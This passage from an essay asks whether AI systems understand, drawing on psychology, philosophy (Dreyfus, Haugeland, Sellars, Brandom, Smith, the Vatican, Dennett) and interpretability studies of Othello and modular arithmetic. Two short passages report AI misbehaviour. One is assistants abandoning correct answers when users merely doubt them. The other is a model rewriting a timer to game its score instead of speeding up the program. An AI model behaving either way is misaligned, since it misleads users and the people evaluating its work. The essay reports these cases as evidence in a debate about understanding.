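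Two years later, Kim, Bedny and colleagues studied what people think an object's colour depends on. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two bananas probably share a colour, that two stop signs probably do too because their colour serves a purpose, and that two cars may well differ. The two groups also reasoned alike about objects the researchers had invented, and gave similar explanations.

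This is nearly the reverse of what Locke expected. The blind participants lacked some of the facts but had the understanding, at least by Woodward's test, since they could say how an object's colour would vary with its kind and purpose. If Bourget is right, they still lack whatever part of grasping "red" consists in seeing it, which these experiments were not designed to measure.

The studies are strong evidence against the view that each concept needs its own sense, but they don't show that concepts need no senses at all. Blind people touch, hear, walk, and talk to others who can correct them, and they may understand colour by building on concepts they learned through their bodies. Testing that possibility requires a learner with no senses.

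### Rating words without a body

Language models trained only on text are the nearest thing to such a learner. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues asked four of them to rate words on the scales people had used in two earlier projects. In one project, 829 people had rated the meanings of words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine they were. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience a thing through each of six senses, including awareness of the inside of the body, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two lists share 4,442 words. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro each rated the words in four separate rounds.

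Xu and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the words. Suppose people say that they experience a hammer most with their hands, then a flower, soup, thunder and justice, and a model gives the order hammer, soup, flower, justice, thunder. Four words are each one place out, so the sum of the squared differences, $\sum d^2$, is 4, and with $n = 5$ words the correlation is

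$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{120} = 0.8.$$

The same order would give 1, and an unrelated order about 0.

GPT-4's correlation with the average human rating was 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm. The pattern has an exception, since the correlation for how exciting a word is was only 0.64. People also disagree with each other, so a fairer test is whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. The table gives the number of comparisons in which Xu and colleagues found no evidence that it did.

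| Ratings | GPT-4 | The other three models together |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly about the body, such as pleasantness and size | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| The senses, such as touch and smell | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement, such as the hand and arm or the torso | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Agreement was weakest on movement, as the claim about concepts predicts. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations. Concepts of movement may depend more on having moved than other concepts do, or people may write less about how their bodies move, in which case more text of the right kind would close the gap. Damage to the brain's motor areas can impair people's understanding of action words, which supports the first explanation. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 supports the second, because neither model had a body.

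Xu and colleagues suspect that the lead comes from images. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales that people associate with sight. The strength of that association accounts for about 70% of the variation in improvement across scales. It accounts for 26% of the variation in the improvement of Gemini, which also learned from images, over PaLM 2. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, and they take this to support their conclusion. However, DeepSeek-V3 works only with text, so its performance casts doubt on the idea that GPT-4 needed images to get its scores.

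The wording of the task limits what the ratings can show. When Xu and colleagues asked the models how much they experienced a thing by smelling it, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much *human beings* experience it that way. The models were then estimating human experience, much as a blind person might estimate how strongly sighted people associate "sunset" with seeing. A model could score well without having our concept of a flower, or score badly only because it is poor at judging what people experience.

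The answers from the two OpenAI models also date from May and June 2023, so the scores are a poor guide to later systems. Other researchers have since found that larger models match human ratings of this kind more closely. But when the models produced words freely, they didn't draw on bodily features as people do. They may have the information but not use it unless asked.

Newer models that learn from images come closer to human judgement in some respects. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million judgements from a text-only model and one that also takes images. For each judgement, a model picked the odd one out of three objects from a set of 1,854. Although neither model had ever handled the objects, their choices grouped them much as people do, into categories such as animals, food and vehicles.

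This supports a weaker claim about concepts than the one Varela, Thompson and Rosch made. A learner without a body can recover much of our conceptual order from text, and a little more from pictures, but it needs an enormous amount of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. A child needs only a few years of talk and a world of objects to handle. A body may therefore be the quickest way to acquire many concepts, but not the only way.

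### Seeing what matters

The claim about relevance concerns what a system does with its concepts, and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was its main defender. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with everyday life through a background of bodily skill and familiarity that they never put into words. Someone betting on a horse considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may also be allergic to a plant that grows by the track, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. No list of relevant facts could be complete, and a rule for choosing the relevant ones would need another rule for when to apply it. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they are already involved in the situation, as bodies with needs and things to do.

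In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, the philosopher John Haugeland, who learned much from Dreyfus, illustrated the problem for Pagondiotis with a sentence from 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to know whether the pen is a writing pen or a playpen. A person sees that the sizes of the box and the pen settle it. A program could store plenty of facts about boxes and pens and still not know that size is the relevant one. If it tried combinations of 1,000 facts, it would have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three to consider. And if the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

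Dreyfus had a mixed record in judging what computers could do. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. According to RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020), Dreyfus wrote the same year that no chess program could play even amateur chess. That was true at the time, but two years later an MIT program beat him. Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) follows the heading "Computers Can't Play Chess" with "Nor Can Dreyfus". In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus conceded that a catalogue of machines' failures doesn't prove intelligent machines impossible. He argued instead that it may be impossible to spell out human context in the explicit, context-free form that a program needs.

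Haugeland may well have been right about that, but language models may have made it irrelevant. Nobody spelled out the background for them. They picked up much of it in training, because what people leave unsaid often leaves traces in what they do say. One of Haugeland's own test sentences was "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet". To tell what "it" refers to, a reader has to know that people hang up wet raincoats to drip. When Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, put this sentence to ChatGPT, it answered that the raincoat was wet and explained why "it" could hardly mean the tub. Lemelin, who defends Haugeland, accepts that today's models appear to meet all the conditions Haugeland set for handling language in context.

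A defender of Dreyfus can answer that a written sentence is the easy case. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is safe to go down the steps, "because there was frost last night", has already looked at the steps and picked out the fact that matters, so the chatbot only has to use it. *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* similarly distinguishes context in the broad sense, which includes the world we live in, from "co-text", the relations between a piece of text and the text around it. Language models work with co-text. In *Being-in-the-World-Model*, millermanschool argues against Dreyfus by using the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, from whom Dreyfus took much of his view. For Heidegger, a "world" is a horizon of meaning and not a collection of physical objects. On that reading, a language model may be closer to having a world than a system that learns physics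 from video. But Heidegger's horizon of meaning opens up for someone who lives within it, so this reply needs a reason to think that the model does more than record it.

Robots provide a more direct test because nobody has selected the facts for them in advance. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, learned from text and images on the web and from recordings of robot movements. When its developers asked it for an improvised hammer, it picked a rock. It succeeded in about 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had learned much less from the web. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's model π0.5 controlled robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

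These results count against the strong version of the claim about relevance, that a system has to grow up as a body to notice what matters. RT-2 apparently learned from the web that hardness and weight make a good hammer, and used this to choose between real objects on a table. But its developers reported that the web data taught it no new movements, and that it could only apply the movements in its robot recordings to new objects. This fits the results from the kittens and the low scores of language models on the hand and the torso. A system can learn which object to pick up from other people's words, but so far it has had to learn the movements from picking things up.

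Dreyfus (2007) raised a further objection in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, which still applies to robots of this kind. He complained that Brooks's robots responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to a changing sense of what was important. To get that sense, he thought, a machine would need something very like a human body, with our needs, pleasures and pains. A person clearing the table stops when they smell smoke. A tidying robot might learn to do the same if its recordings included fires, but the example suggests that what is relevant depends on what one cares about.

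### Having something at stake

Haugeland wrote in 1979 that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He was talking about reading. Suppose a man in a story lets his brother take the blame for a theft and can't enjoy the money. A reader who follows every sentence but has no idea why the man is miserable hasn't understood the story. Haugeland thought that only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts over time, can care about guilt, folly or self-respect, and that only such a being can really read.

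He also applied the thought to science, saying in the interview with Pagondiotis that someone who didn't give a damn whether theory and observation agree couldn't be a scientist. So his remark is about more than emotion. Caring makes a mistake count as a mistake *for* someone and gives them a reason to correct it.

Lemelin builds on this to explain why the success of language models doesn't refute Haugeland's view. Lemelin thinks that caring changes the character of the whole, so what a model without it does with a text isn't reading at all, however good the results. Many people on both sides of the debate assume instead that understanding comes from adding something to the machinery, such as more data, another skill or a special ingredient. On Lemelin's account, no test of performance could refute Haugeland's view, but its defenders still have something to explain. If two readers give the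 same answers about the guilty brother and only one of them cares, they need to say what that reader has understood that the other has not.

Haugeland wrote that machines lack a personality "at present", not that only living things can care. An article in Epoché Magazine (2023) interprets his remark in terms of the idea that our lives are finite, and suggests that people might yet make computers that give a damn. The claim that caring requires life needs a further argument, which Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set out in 2009. They agreed with Brooks that a mind needs to sense and act, but argued that sensors and motors aren't enough, because a robot's goals still belong to its designer. They added that the system must continually produce and maintain itself, and must regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to whether they threaten its survival.

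A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food for it only because it has to keep rebuilding itself and would fall apart if it stopped. The sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, though nothing in its chemistry makes it good in itself. A robot that returns to its charger looks similar, but if its battery runs down, it sits unchanged until someone plugs it in.

Critics can reply that the bacterium didn't choose its goals either, since natural selection gave them to it. Froese and Ziemke would answer that the bacterium now sustains those goals by its own activity. That does seem to be a real difference between bacteria and today's robots, but it is harder to see why it should be a difference in *understanding*. Suppose a drug made a mathematician immune to death and injury. It would be odd if taking it made her stop understanding prime numbers. One can say that she acquired her understanding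 while she was mortal, but then her understanding depends on her history rather than on any danger she faces now. The bacterium raises the opposite problem, since its survival is at stake and yet, on most accounts, it understands nothing about sugar.

The requirement for having a mind has also changed in a suspicious way. Larry Hauser remarks in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* that philosophers once denied minds to animals because animals couldn't calculate, and now deny them to machines because machines lack the senses and emotions that we share with animals. This doesn't refute the current view, since the older philosophers may have been wrong.

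Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann apply the enactive view to language models. In Downes's summary, they hold that cognition rests on embodiment, participation and precariousness, and that none of these is computational. Downes objects that language models aren't computational in the sense they attack either, because the models don't work from a complete set of rules. The same objection applies to the most ambitious argument of this kind, which Johannes Jaeger and colleagues published in 2024. They point out that a computer can solve a problem only once someone has defined its goal and the permitted steps. The world doesn't come divided into defined problems, so an organism first has to define one by picking out what is relevant to it. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do this in general, because an algorithm needs a problem that is already defined. They think organisms can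 do it because organisms make themselves and have to keep doing so to survive.

The argument connects the claim about stakes to the claim about relevance, which makes part of it testable. It implies that machines with nothing at stake should keep failing in open-ended situations, where nobody has defined the problem for them. Robots that can work in unfamiliar kitchens are some early evidence against this, though people still tell them what to tidy.

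This evidence can't test the rest of the claim about stakes. In the terms that Chen and colleagues use, that part of the claim adds a requirement to understanding that is neither an internal model nor an ability. The kittens, the blind participants and the people who rated words were all alive, so comparing them can't show what being alive contributes. The language models weren't alive, but the ratings measured only how well the models matched people. If a machine one day copes with an unfamiliar house as well as a cat does, Jaeger and colleagues will have to give up their argument about relevance, but Froese and Ziemke could still maintain that nothing in the house matters to the machine.

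## The argument that understanding means answering to reasons and to truth

Some philosophers who want more from a machine than good performance ask whether it can answer for what it says, rather than whether it has a body or is alive. When a woman tells her neighbour that the ice on the steps has melted, he can ask how she knows, and if he slips on the ice, she has to admit that she was wrong. On this view, people understand a claim if they know what counts for and against it and let that decide whether they stand by it.

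### The parrot and the speaker

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the view its classic form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Its best-known illustration is a parrot, which Robert Brandom uses in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation* to explain Sellars. A trainer teaches the parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it becomes exactly as reliable as a person at responding differently to red things and to other things. Brandom points out that this is a modest achievement. Iron also responds differently to different surroundings, rusting in some and not in others, and so do thermostats and land mines.

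The speaker, unlike the parrot, treats "red" as following from "scarlet", implying "coloured" and ruling out "green". For Brandom, grasping the concept of red consists in being able to make such inferences, so nobody could have that concept and no others. We can learn something from the parrot's squawk, as we can from a thermostat's response, but the squawk means nothing to the parrot.

Sellars set a further condition for knowledge, which is that speakers must recognise the authority of their own reports. He was responding to an account on which someone who says "This is green" knows that it is green as long as they reliably say so when, and only when, they are looking at something green in normal conditions. This account is similar to what the British philosopher H. H. Price had criticised as the "thermometer view", on which the word "red" gets its meaning from its grammar and from our habit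 of saying it when we see red things. Sellars agreed that reliability gives the report some authority, since other people can infer from it that there is something green nearby. But he thought the speaker also has to know that when she says "green" in daylight, there usually is something green in front of her.

His story about a tie shop shows what this recognition lets a person do. John sells ties and is good at naming their colours. After the shop installs electric lights, he finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue outside. He still has the urge to call them green, but he learns to say "It looks green" instead, whereas a parrot under the same lights would go on saying "green". On Brandom's reading, John is voicing the same response as before but declining to endorse it.

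The condition seems to make it impossible to start learning. If John can't know that a tie is green without knowing that his reports are reliable, and can't know they are reliable without having observed many green things, he could never have made his first observation. Sellars answered that John's early responses need not have been knowledge at the time. As a child, John made the right noises in front of green things, much as the parrot does. Now that he has the concepts, he can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence of his reliability. A learner can therefore start out like the parrot and become a speaker, which leaves open whether a machine could do the same.

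### Keeping score and seeing that something is so

Sellars concluded that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in "the logical space of reasons" rather than describing what goes on inside them. He meant the practice of justifying what one says and being answerable for it.

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom describes this practice as a game in which speakers keep score on one another. Suppose Ann says that a tie is scarlet. She has committed herself to its being red, whether or not she thought of that. If nearly all the scarlet ties in the shop are silk, she is also entitled to say that it is silk, though she doesn't have to. She can't be entitled to say that it is green. Ben can ask why she thinks the tie is scarlet, and if she later calls it green, he can make her withdraw one of the two claims.

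The game also makes it possible to be wrong, which critics said mere associations between words could not do. If Ann insists that the tie is scarlet but not red, she is mistaken, however many people talk as she does. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom equates being rational with being able, in practice, to tell what is a reason for what and to distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

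John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, accepted the idea of the space of reasons but thought that beliefs within it could lose their connection to the world. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argued that if the sight of a tie merely causes someone to say "blue", the sight explains why they said it but gives them no reason to believe it. If only beliefs can justify beliefs, though, they could all fit together and still have nothing to do with ties. McDowell's solution was that experience already involves concepts. I see *that the tie is blue*, and what I see is my reason for believing it. Brandom, by contrast, thinks that a reliable response is enough to link a belief to the world, as long as the response has a role in reasoning.

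Brandom and McDowell would therefore ask different things of a machine. According to Brandom, Sellars requires both responses to the world and inferences from one claim to another, and inferences without responses are empty. A language model that takes in only text moves from words to words, so it would be empty on this account. Bender and Koller reached much the same conclusion for other reasons. A model that also takes in photographs can call a tie blue in response to a picture. Brandom would then ask whether it uses the report as John does, for instance by trusting it less when the lighting is poor. McDowell would also ask whether the picture gives the model an experience that could be its reason for the report, and it is hard to see what test could settle that.

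### Reckoning and judgement

The late Canadian philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith asked for more than skill in giving reasons. *Reckoning and Judgment*, his summary of the thesis of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculation at which computers excel, and it includes what today's learning systems do. Judgement is dispassionate, deliberate thought that suits the situation and rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith expected reckoning systems to change the world, but he thought nothing in AI as then conceived came near judgement. According to a review of the book in *Philosophy Now*, he thought more computing power would not remove the barrier, because it lies in how algorithms engage with the world.

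Smith's main reason is that judgement requires a commitment to the world itself and not just to one's representations of it. Imagine a woman who drives to a bridge that is on her map and finds that a flood has washed it away. She takes the map to be wrong, and not merely to conflict with another piece of data, because she takes it to be *about* the river and so to be right only if it matches what is there. He thought that AI systems manipulate representations without any sense that there is a world to which those representations must answer.

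He also held that the world doesn't come divided into the objects and categories that a system uses to describe it. Suppose a hospital program sorts patients into smokers and non-smokers, and a man gave up smoking last week after thirty years. Both labels are misleading. A doctor who cares more about the patient than the form will notice this, while a system committed only to its categories has no reason to look beyond them. Like Haugeland, Smith added that only a being with something at stake can be committed to the world rather than just to its categories.

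The success of language models since 2019 is little evidence against Smith, who never doubted that reckoning would be powerful. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against him. A car with cameras also drops the bridge from its route when it detects open water. Smith can reply that the car has merely replaced one representation with another, whereas the woman treats both her map and her eyesight as answerable to the river. Yet a well-designed car also gives its cameras less weight in fog, which is roughly what John learned to do with his eyesight under electric light. If judgement differs from making such adjustments in many more situations, Smith has to say how, and his answer relies heavily on ethical commitment.

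### The Catholic version

The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from a much older account of the mind. *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025 by the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education, argues that "intelligence" means different things in people and machines. In people it is a faculty of the whole person, whereas AI researchers define it by function, usually assuming that engineers can break the mind's activities down into steps for a machine to carry out. The document says that Turing's test judges only whether a machine's answers are suitable, not how it produces them. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think, and that "thinking" in a machine could only mean calculation.

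Their positive account comes from the thirteenth-century theologian and philosopher Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished two ways a single intelligence works. *Ratio*, or reason, moves step by step to a judgement. *Intellectus*, or intellect, grasps a truth directly. Aquinas compared reasoning to movement and understanding to rest. A student uses *ratio* when she works through a proof line by line, and *intellectus* when she sees that a line follows or that a whole must be greater than its part.

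According to the Vatican, *intellectus* comes before argument and grounds it. An argument by Lewis Carroll, which doesn't depend on religion, gives this some support. Suppose a student accepts that all ties in the box are silk and that this tie is in the box, but doesn't see that this tie must be silk. A teacher could add a rule saying that if the first two claims are true, then so is the third. The student then has to see that the rule applies here, and if he doesn't, another rule won't help. At some point he must simply see that a conclusion follows. One could conclude that a machine with only rules and data never sees that anything follows.

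But a pocket calculator applies the rules of arithmetic without seeing that they apply, and it doesn't get stuck. It is built to follow them correctly, and a person's ability to draw the conclusion might likewise be a trained disposition. Sellars's attack on the "Myth of the Given" raises a different doubt. He rejected the idea that our knowledge of the world rests on episodes of awareness that need no further justification, and a direct grasp of truth that grounds all argument looks rather like such an episode. A follower of Aquinas can answer that Sellars was writing about what we learn from the senses, while *intellectus* also concerns first principles such as the one about wholes and parts.

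The Vatican then argues that human intelligence is more than acquiring facts or performing tasks, because it involves openness to life's ultimate questions and an orientation towards truth and goodness. People develop it by living in a body, through experiences such as illness and friendship. AI, by contrast, learns from data that include records of human experience. The Vatican therefore prefers to call AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

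In paragraph 99 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV ties AI's power to data processing and denies that AI understands what it produces. Someone who thinks that understanding is a kind of information processing would accept the first claim and reject the second, so the denial depends on the richer account of intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova*.

In *Antiqua et nova*, a commentary on the note of the same name, Alexander Filipović welcomes the note's account of human beings but thinks it separates them too sharply from their tools. He argues that people can approach the true and the good only with technologies and other instruments of knowledge. An astronomer, for example, knows distant galaxies only through telescopes and computers. Filipović suggests that relationships with machines might therefore help us understand the truth. His objection leaves open whether the machine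 itself grasps anything.

### What rests on theology

The Catholic documents combine claims that depend on faith with claims that anyone could defend.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A suitable answer doesn't tell us how a system produced it | Philosophy, and Ned Block argues for much the same point |
| Human intelligence grows through bodily experience and relationships | Psychology and everyday observation |
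| Understanding takes a direct grasp of truth as well as step-by-step reasoning | Aquinas's account of the mind, which a non-believer can accept |
| The intellect's power to transcend the material world belongs to the soul | Theology, though Aquinas also gave philosophical arguments that the intellect is immaterial |
| Intelligence is a gift from God and part of his image in human beings | Theology |

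The claims that don't need theology could support the conclusion that today's AI lacks part of human intelligence. They don't establish that every future machine must lack it, since a robot might one day learn through a body and with other people. The Vatican departments write in a footnote that even an AI that was as capable as a person and appeared truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature". That claim requires either the claim about the soul or an argument like Searle's that functioning is never enough. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment.

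The Church teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and not from any skill, so an unconscious person has the same dignity as a brilliant one. By this standard, a machine that understood everything would not lower anyone's worth, so the Church's moral teaching about AI doesn't depend on this argument being correct.

Sellars, Brandom, McDowell and Smith do not rely on theology. Sellars held that in describing and explaining the world "science is the measure of all things". McDowell thought that people enter the space of reasons through upbringing, which gives them a "second nature" that is no more supernatural than good manners. The ethical commitment in Smith's account doesn't require a God either. Their views therefore leave more room for the possibility that a machine might qualify as understanding.

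### Competence without comprehension

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett argued that competence can come before comprehension. Most people assume that comprehension must come first and make competence possible, as an architect understands a building before the builders start. Dennett argued that Darwin and Turing had each refuted this assumption. Darwin explained how natural selection could produce superb designs without understanding anything, and Turing explained how a machine could do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett called this "competence without comprehension".

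There are often good reasons for what animals do, even though the animals don't know them. A newly hatched cuckoo gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, but it has no idea that this is why it does so. Termites build ventilated mounds that look planned, though no termite has a plan. Dennett applied the same idea to people. A neuron understands no more than a termite does, yet billions of neurons together make up someone who understands architecture. He concluded that comprehension consists of competences, built up by degrees, and is not a separate power that produces them.

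People often dismiss chatbots with Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension". His own argument makes that harder to justify, because a critic would have to name the missing competences. If a machine could explain why a house burned down, say what would have happened with sound wiring, defend its explanation and withdraw it for good reasons, there would be nothing left for the word "comprehension" to describe. Dennett didn't think the AI systems of 2017 had got that far, and saw them as tools that depended on their users' understanding.

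Sellars could accept nearly all of this. John began with a child's competence at saying "green" and gained comprehension by adding other abilities. Dennett likewise thought people differ from cuckoos because they can state their reasons and argue about them. The disagreement is with those who think no collection of competences could amount to understanding, and they have to say what else it takes. Bourget would say experience, and the Vatican's answer includes the soul.

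### Could a machine give and ask for reasons?

If Brandom is right, nothing rules out a machine that understands. He treats grasping a concept as a practical skill, and he thinks that for Sellars's purposes it makes no essential difference whether a mere responder is a feeling creature or an artefact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*, Sellars may have been the first to give an explicitly functionalist account of states that are about something. Thermostats and parrots both lack understanding because they can't tell what follows from a claim, what supports it and what conflicts with it. A machine that could do this would have what they lack. Current chatbots can readily say that scarlet things are red and that a tie can't be red and green all over.

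In *Between Saying and Doing* (2008), Brandom doubted that programmers could break down our ability to update our beliefs into simpler steps that don't already involve language, because any new fact might matter to any old belief. But he accepted that people acquire this ability by training, and developers of language models also rely on training instead of writing out the steps.

A chatbot more clearly lacks the standing of someone who makes a commitment. If Ann tells Ben that a mushroom is safe and it makes him ill, he can blame her, and she has reason to be more careful about mushrooms. If a chatbot tells him the same thing, he will probably blame the company or himself. The Vatican argues that this is right, since only people can be morally responsible, and that whoever uses AI to make a decision remains answerable for it. A chatbot may also repeat a claim it withdrew in an earlier conversation,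 because the correction usually doesn't change the model.

A defender of machine understanding can reply that Brandom's commitments depend on how people treat one another, and that people could start treating machines as answerable. We already hold companies to their promises, though companies have no brains. But companies act through people who understand those promises. If being treated as answerable were enough for understanding, people could make a weathercock understand by criticising its forecasts. A machine must therefore also respond to criticism in the right way, which is easier to test than whether it has made a commitment.

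### Changing an answer for a reason

Sellars thought our knowledge of the world is rational because it is a "self-correcting enterprise" in which we can challenge any claim, though not all of them at once. Language models can now do something that looks like this. Suppose a chatbot gives 17 × 24 as 406. If a user points out that 7 × 4 is 28, so the answer must end in 8, the chatbot will normally redo the calculation and get 408. Reasoning models often catch such slips in their own intermediate text before they answer. Coding models run their programs, read the error messages and change the code.

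Revising an answer isn't enough, though, because a system might do it for the wrong reason, such as imitating the many people online who apologise and say something else when contradicted. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants often gave up a correct answer when a user merely doubted it and asked whether the assistant was sure. These assistants are old by now, but the finding suggests how to test newer ones.

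Suppose two chatbots both correct 90 out of 100 wrong answers when a user points out the mistake. Users then object to 100 right answers without giving any reason, and one chatbot abandons 5 of them while the other abandons 60. Only the first has much claim to be responding to reasons, since the second often changes its answer whether or not the user gives a reason. *The Philosophy of Language Models* recommends similar care in interpreting any test, because a model can get the right answers by exploiting superficial patterns and can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

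A model's response to error messages is better evidence that it answers to truth than its response to a user's objections, because it can't fix a broken program by pleasing someone. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that models sometimes cheated by tampering with the code that scored their work. One model that was supposed to make a program faster rewrote the timer instead. The program was still as slow as before, so Smith could say that this model was committed to its score and not to the world.

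The model that rewrote the timer may still have understood its task. A forger is dishonest, but he understands banknotes, because he has to know what makes one genuine. So commitment to the truth may be necessary for judgement in Smith's sense but not for understanding. Brandom would still require the forger to know which facts would expose him and why they would count against him, and could require the same of the model.

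## What researchers find inside language models

Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes its answers for good reasons, and they can also look inside the model to see how it arrives at them. They want to know whether a program that learns only to continue sequences builds a *world model*, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world is arranged and that the program uses to predict or act. The program might instead rely on shortcuts, such as which words tend to follow which. On model-based accounts of understanding, having a world model is most of the difference between a system that understands and one that doesn't.

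Language models are easier to examine than brains because researchers can record every number inside them and change any of them to see what happens. Finding out what the numbers stand for is harder, since nobody chose them.

### Reading a state and changing it

At each step, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its internal state. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to read one fact from that list. To test whether the state records that a lamp in a story is on, they could run the model on thousands of stories, saving the list each time and noting whether the lamp was on. From these examples the probe learns a weight for each number in the list, plus a constant. If the list had only two numbers, and the probe learned the weights 2 and −1 and the constant −1, the state (3, 1) would score 2 × 3 − 1 − 1 = 4, and the state (1, 2) would score 2 × 1 −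 2 − 1 = −1. A positive score means "on" and a negative score means "off". If the probe is also right about new stories, the state contains information about whether the lamp is on.

A linear probe separates "on" from "off" with a straight boundary. A non-linear probe can draw more complicated boundaries, but a powerful one may compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

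Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. A doctor can estimate a patient's age from an X-ray, but the bones don't use that information. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change its internal state until the probe's reading is false, then check whether the model's output changes to match. If it does, the model was using that part of its state.

### A board that nobody showed the network

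In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far therefore doesn't directly show which discs are black.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", without the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and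 its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of every square from the model's internal state. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, while the best non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong. Similar non-linear probes on an untrained network got about 26% wrong, so most of the information came from training.

Finally, the researchers picked a square, changed the model's internal state until the probe classified the square as a different colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the model made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Measured against the altered boards, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors. The model can't have memorised what to do on boards that no legal game can produce, but the intervention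 also worked on 1,000 of those, with an average of 0.06 errors compared with 2.59.

Li and colleagues had looked for "black" and "white", but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for black, white and empty never exceeded 75%. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot capture that condition because it can draw only straight boundaries. Using the "mine" and "yours" distinction, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's colour in the model's representation of the board by adding a single list of numbers to the internal state, which left only 0.10 errors per position.

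Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board state. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Changing the model's internal board state late in the game still changed its moves, so it apparently used both methods.

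In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

### From a table to a rule

Othello gives a model a board to keep track of, but arithmetic is a clearer test of whether a model finds a rule, because the alternative is memorising a table like LOOK-UP's. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a single-layer network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them.

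The network soon got all its training sums right but few of the sums it had not trained on, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's internal settings how it now did the sums. For 55 + 71, the ordinary total is 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. The network's method works like a dial with 113 marks, each about 3.19 degrees from the next. The number 55 is a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2, which together make 401.4 degrees. The first 360 degrees bring the dial back to its start, which has the same effect as subtracting 113, and the remaining 41.4 degrees take it to mark 13.

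The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\,\cos y - \sin x\,\sin y.$$

For 55 and 71 this gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. The network computes the sine the same way. It then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, which is 1 when they coincide.

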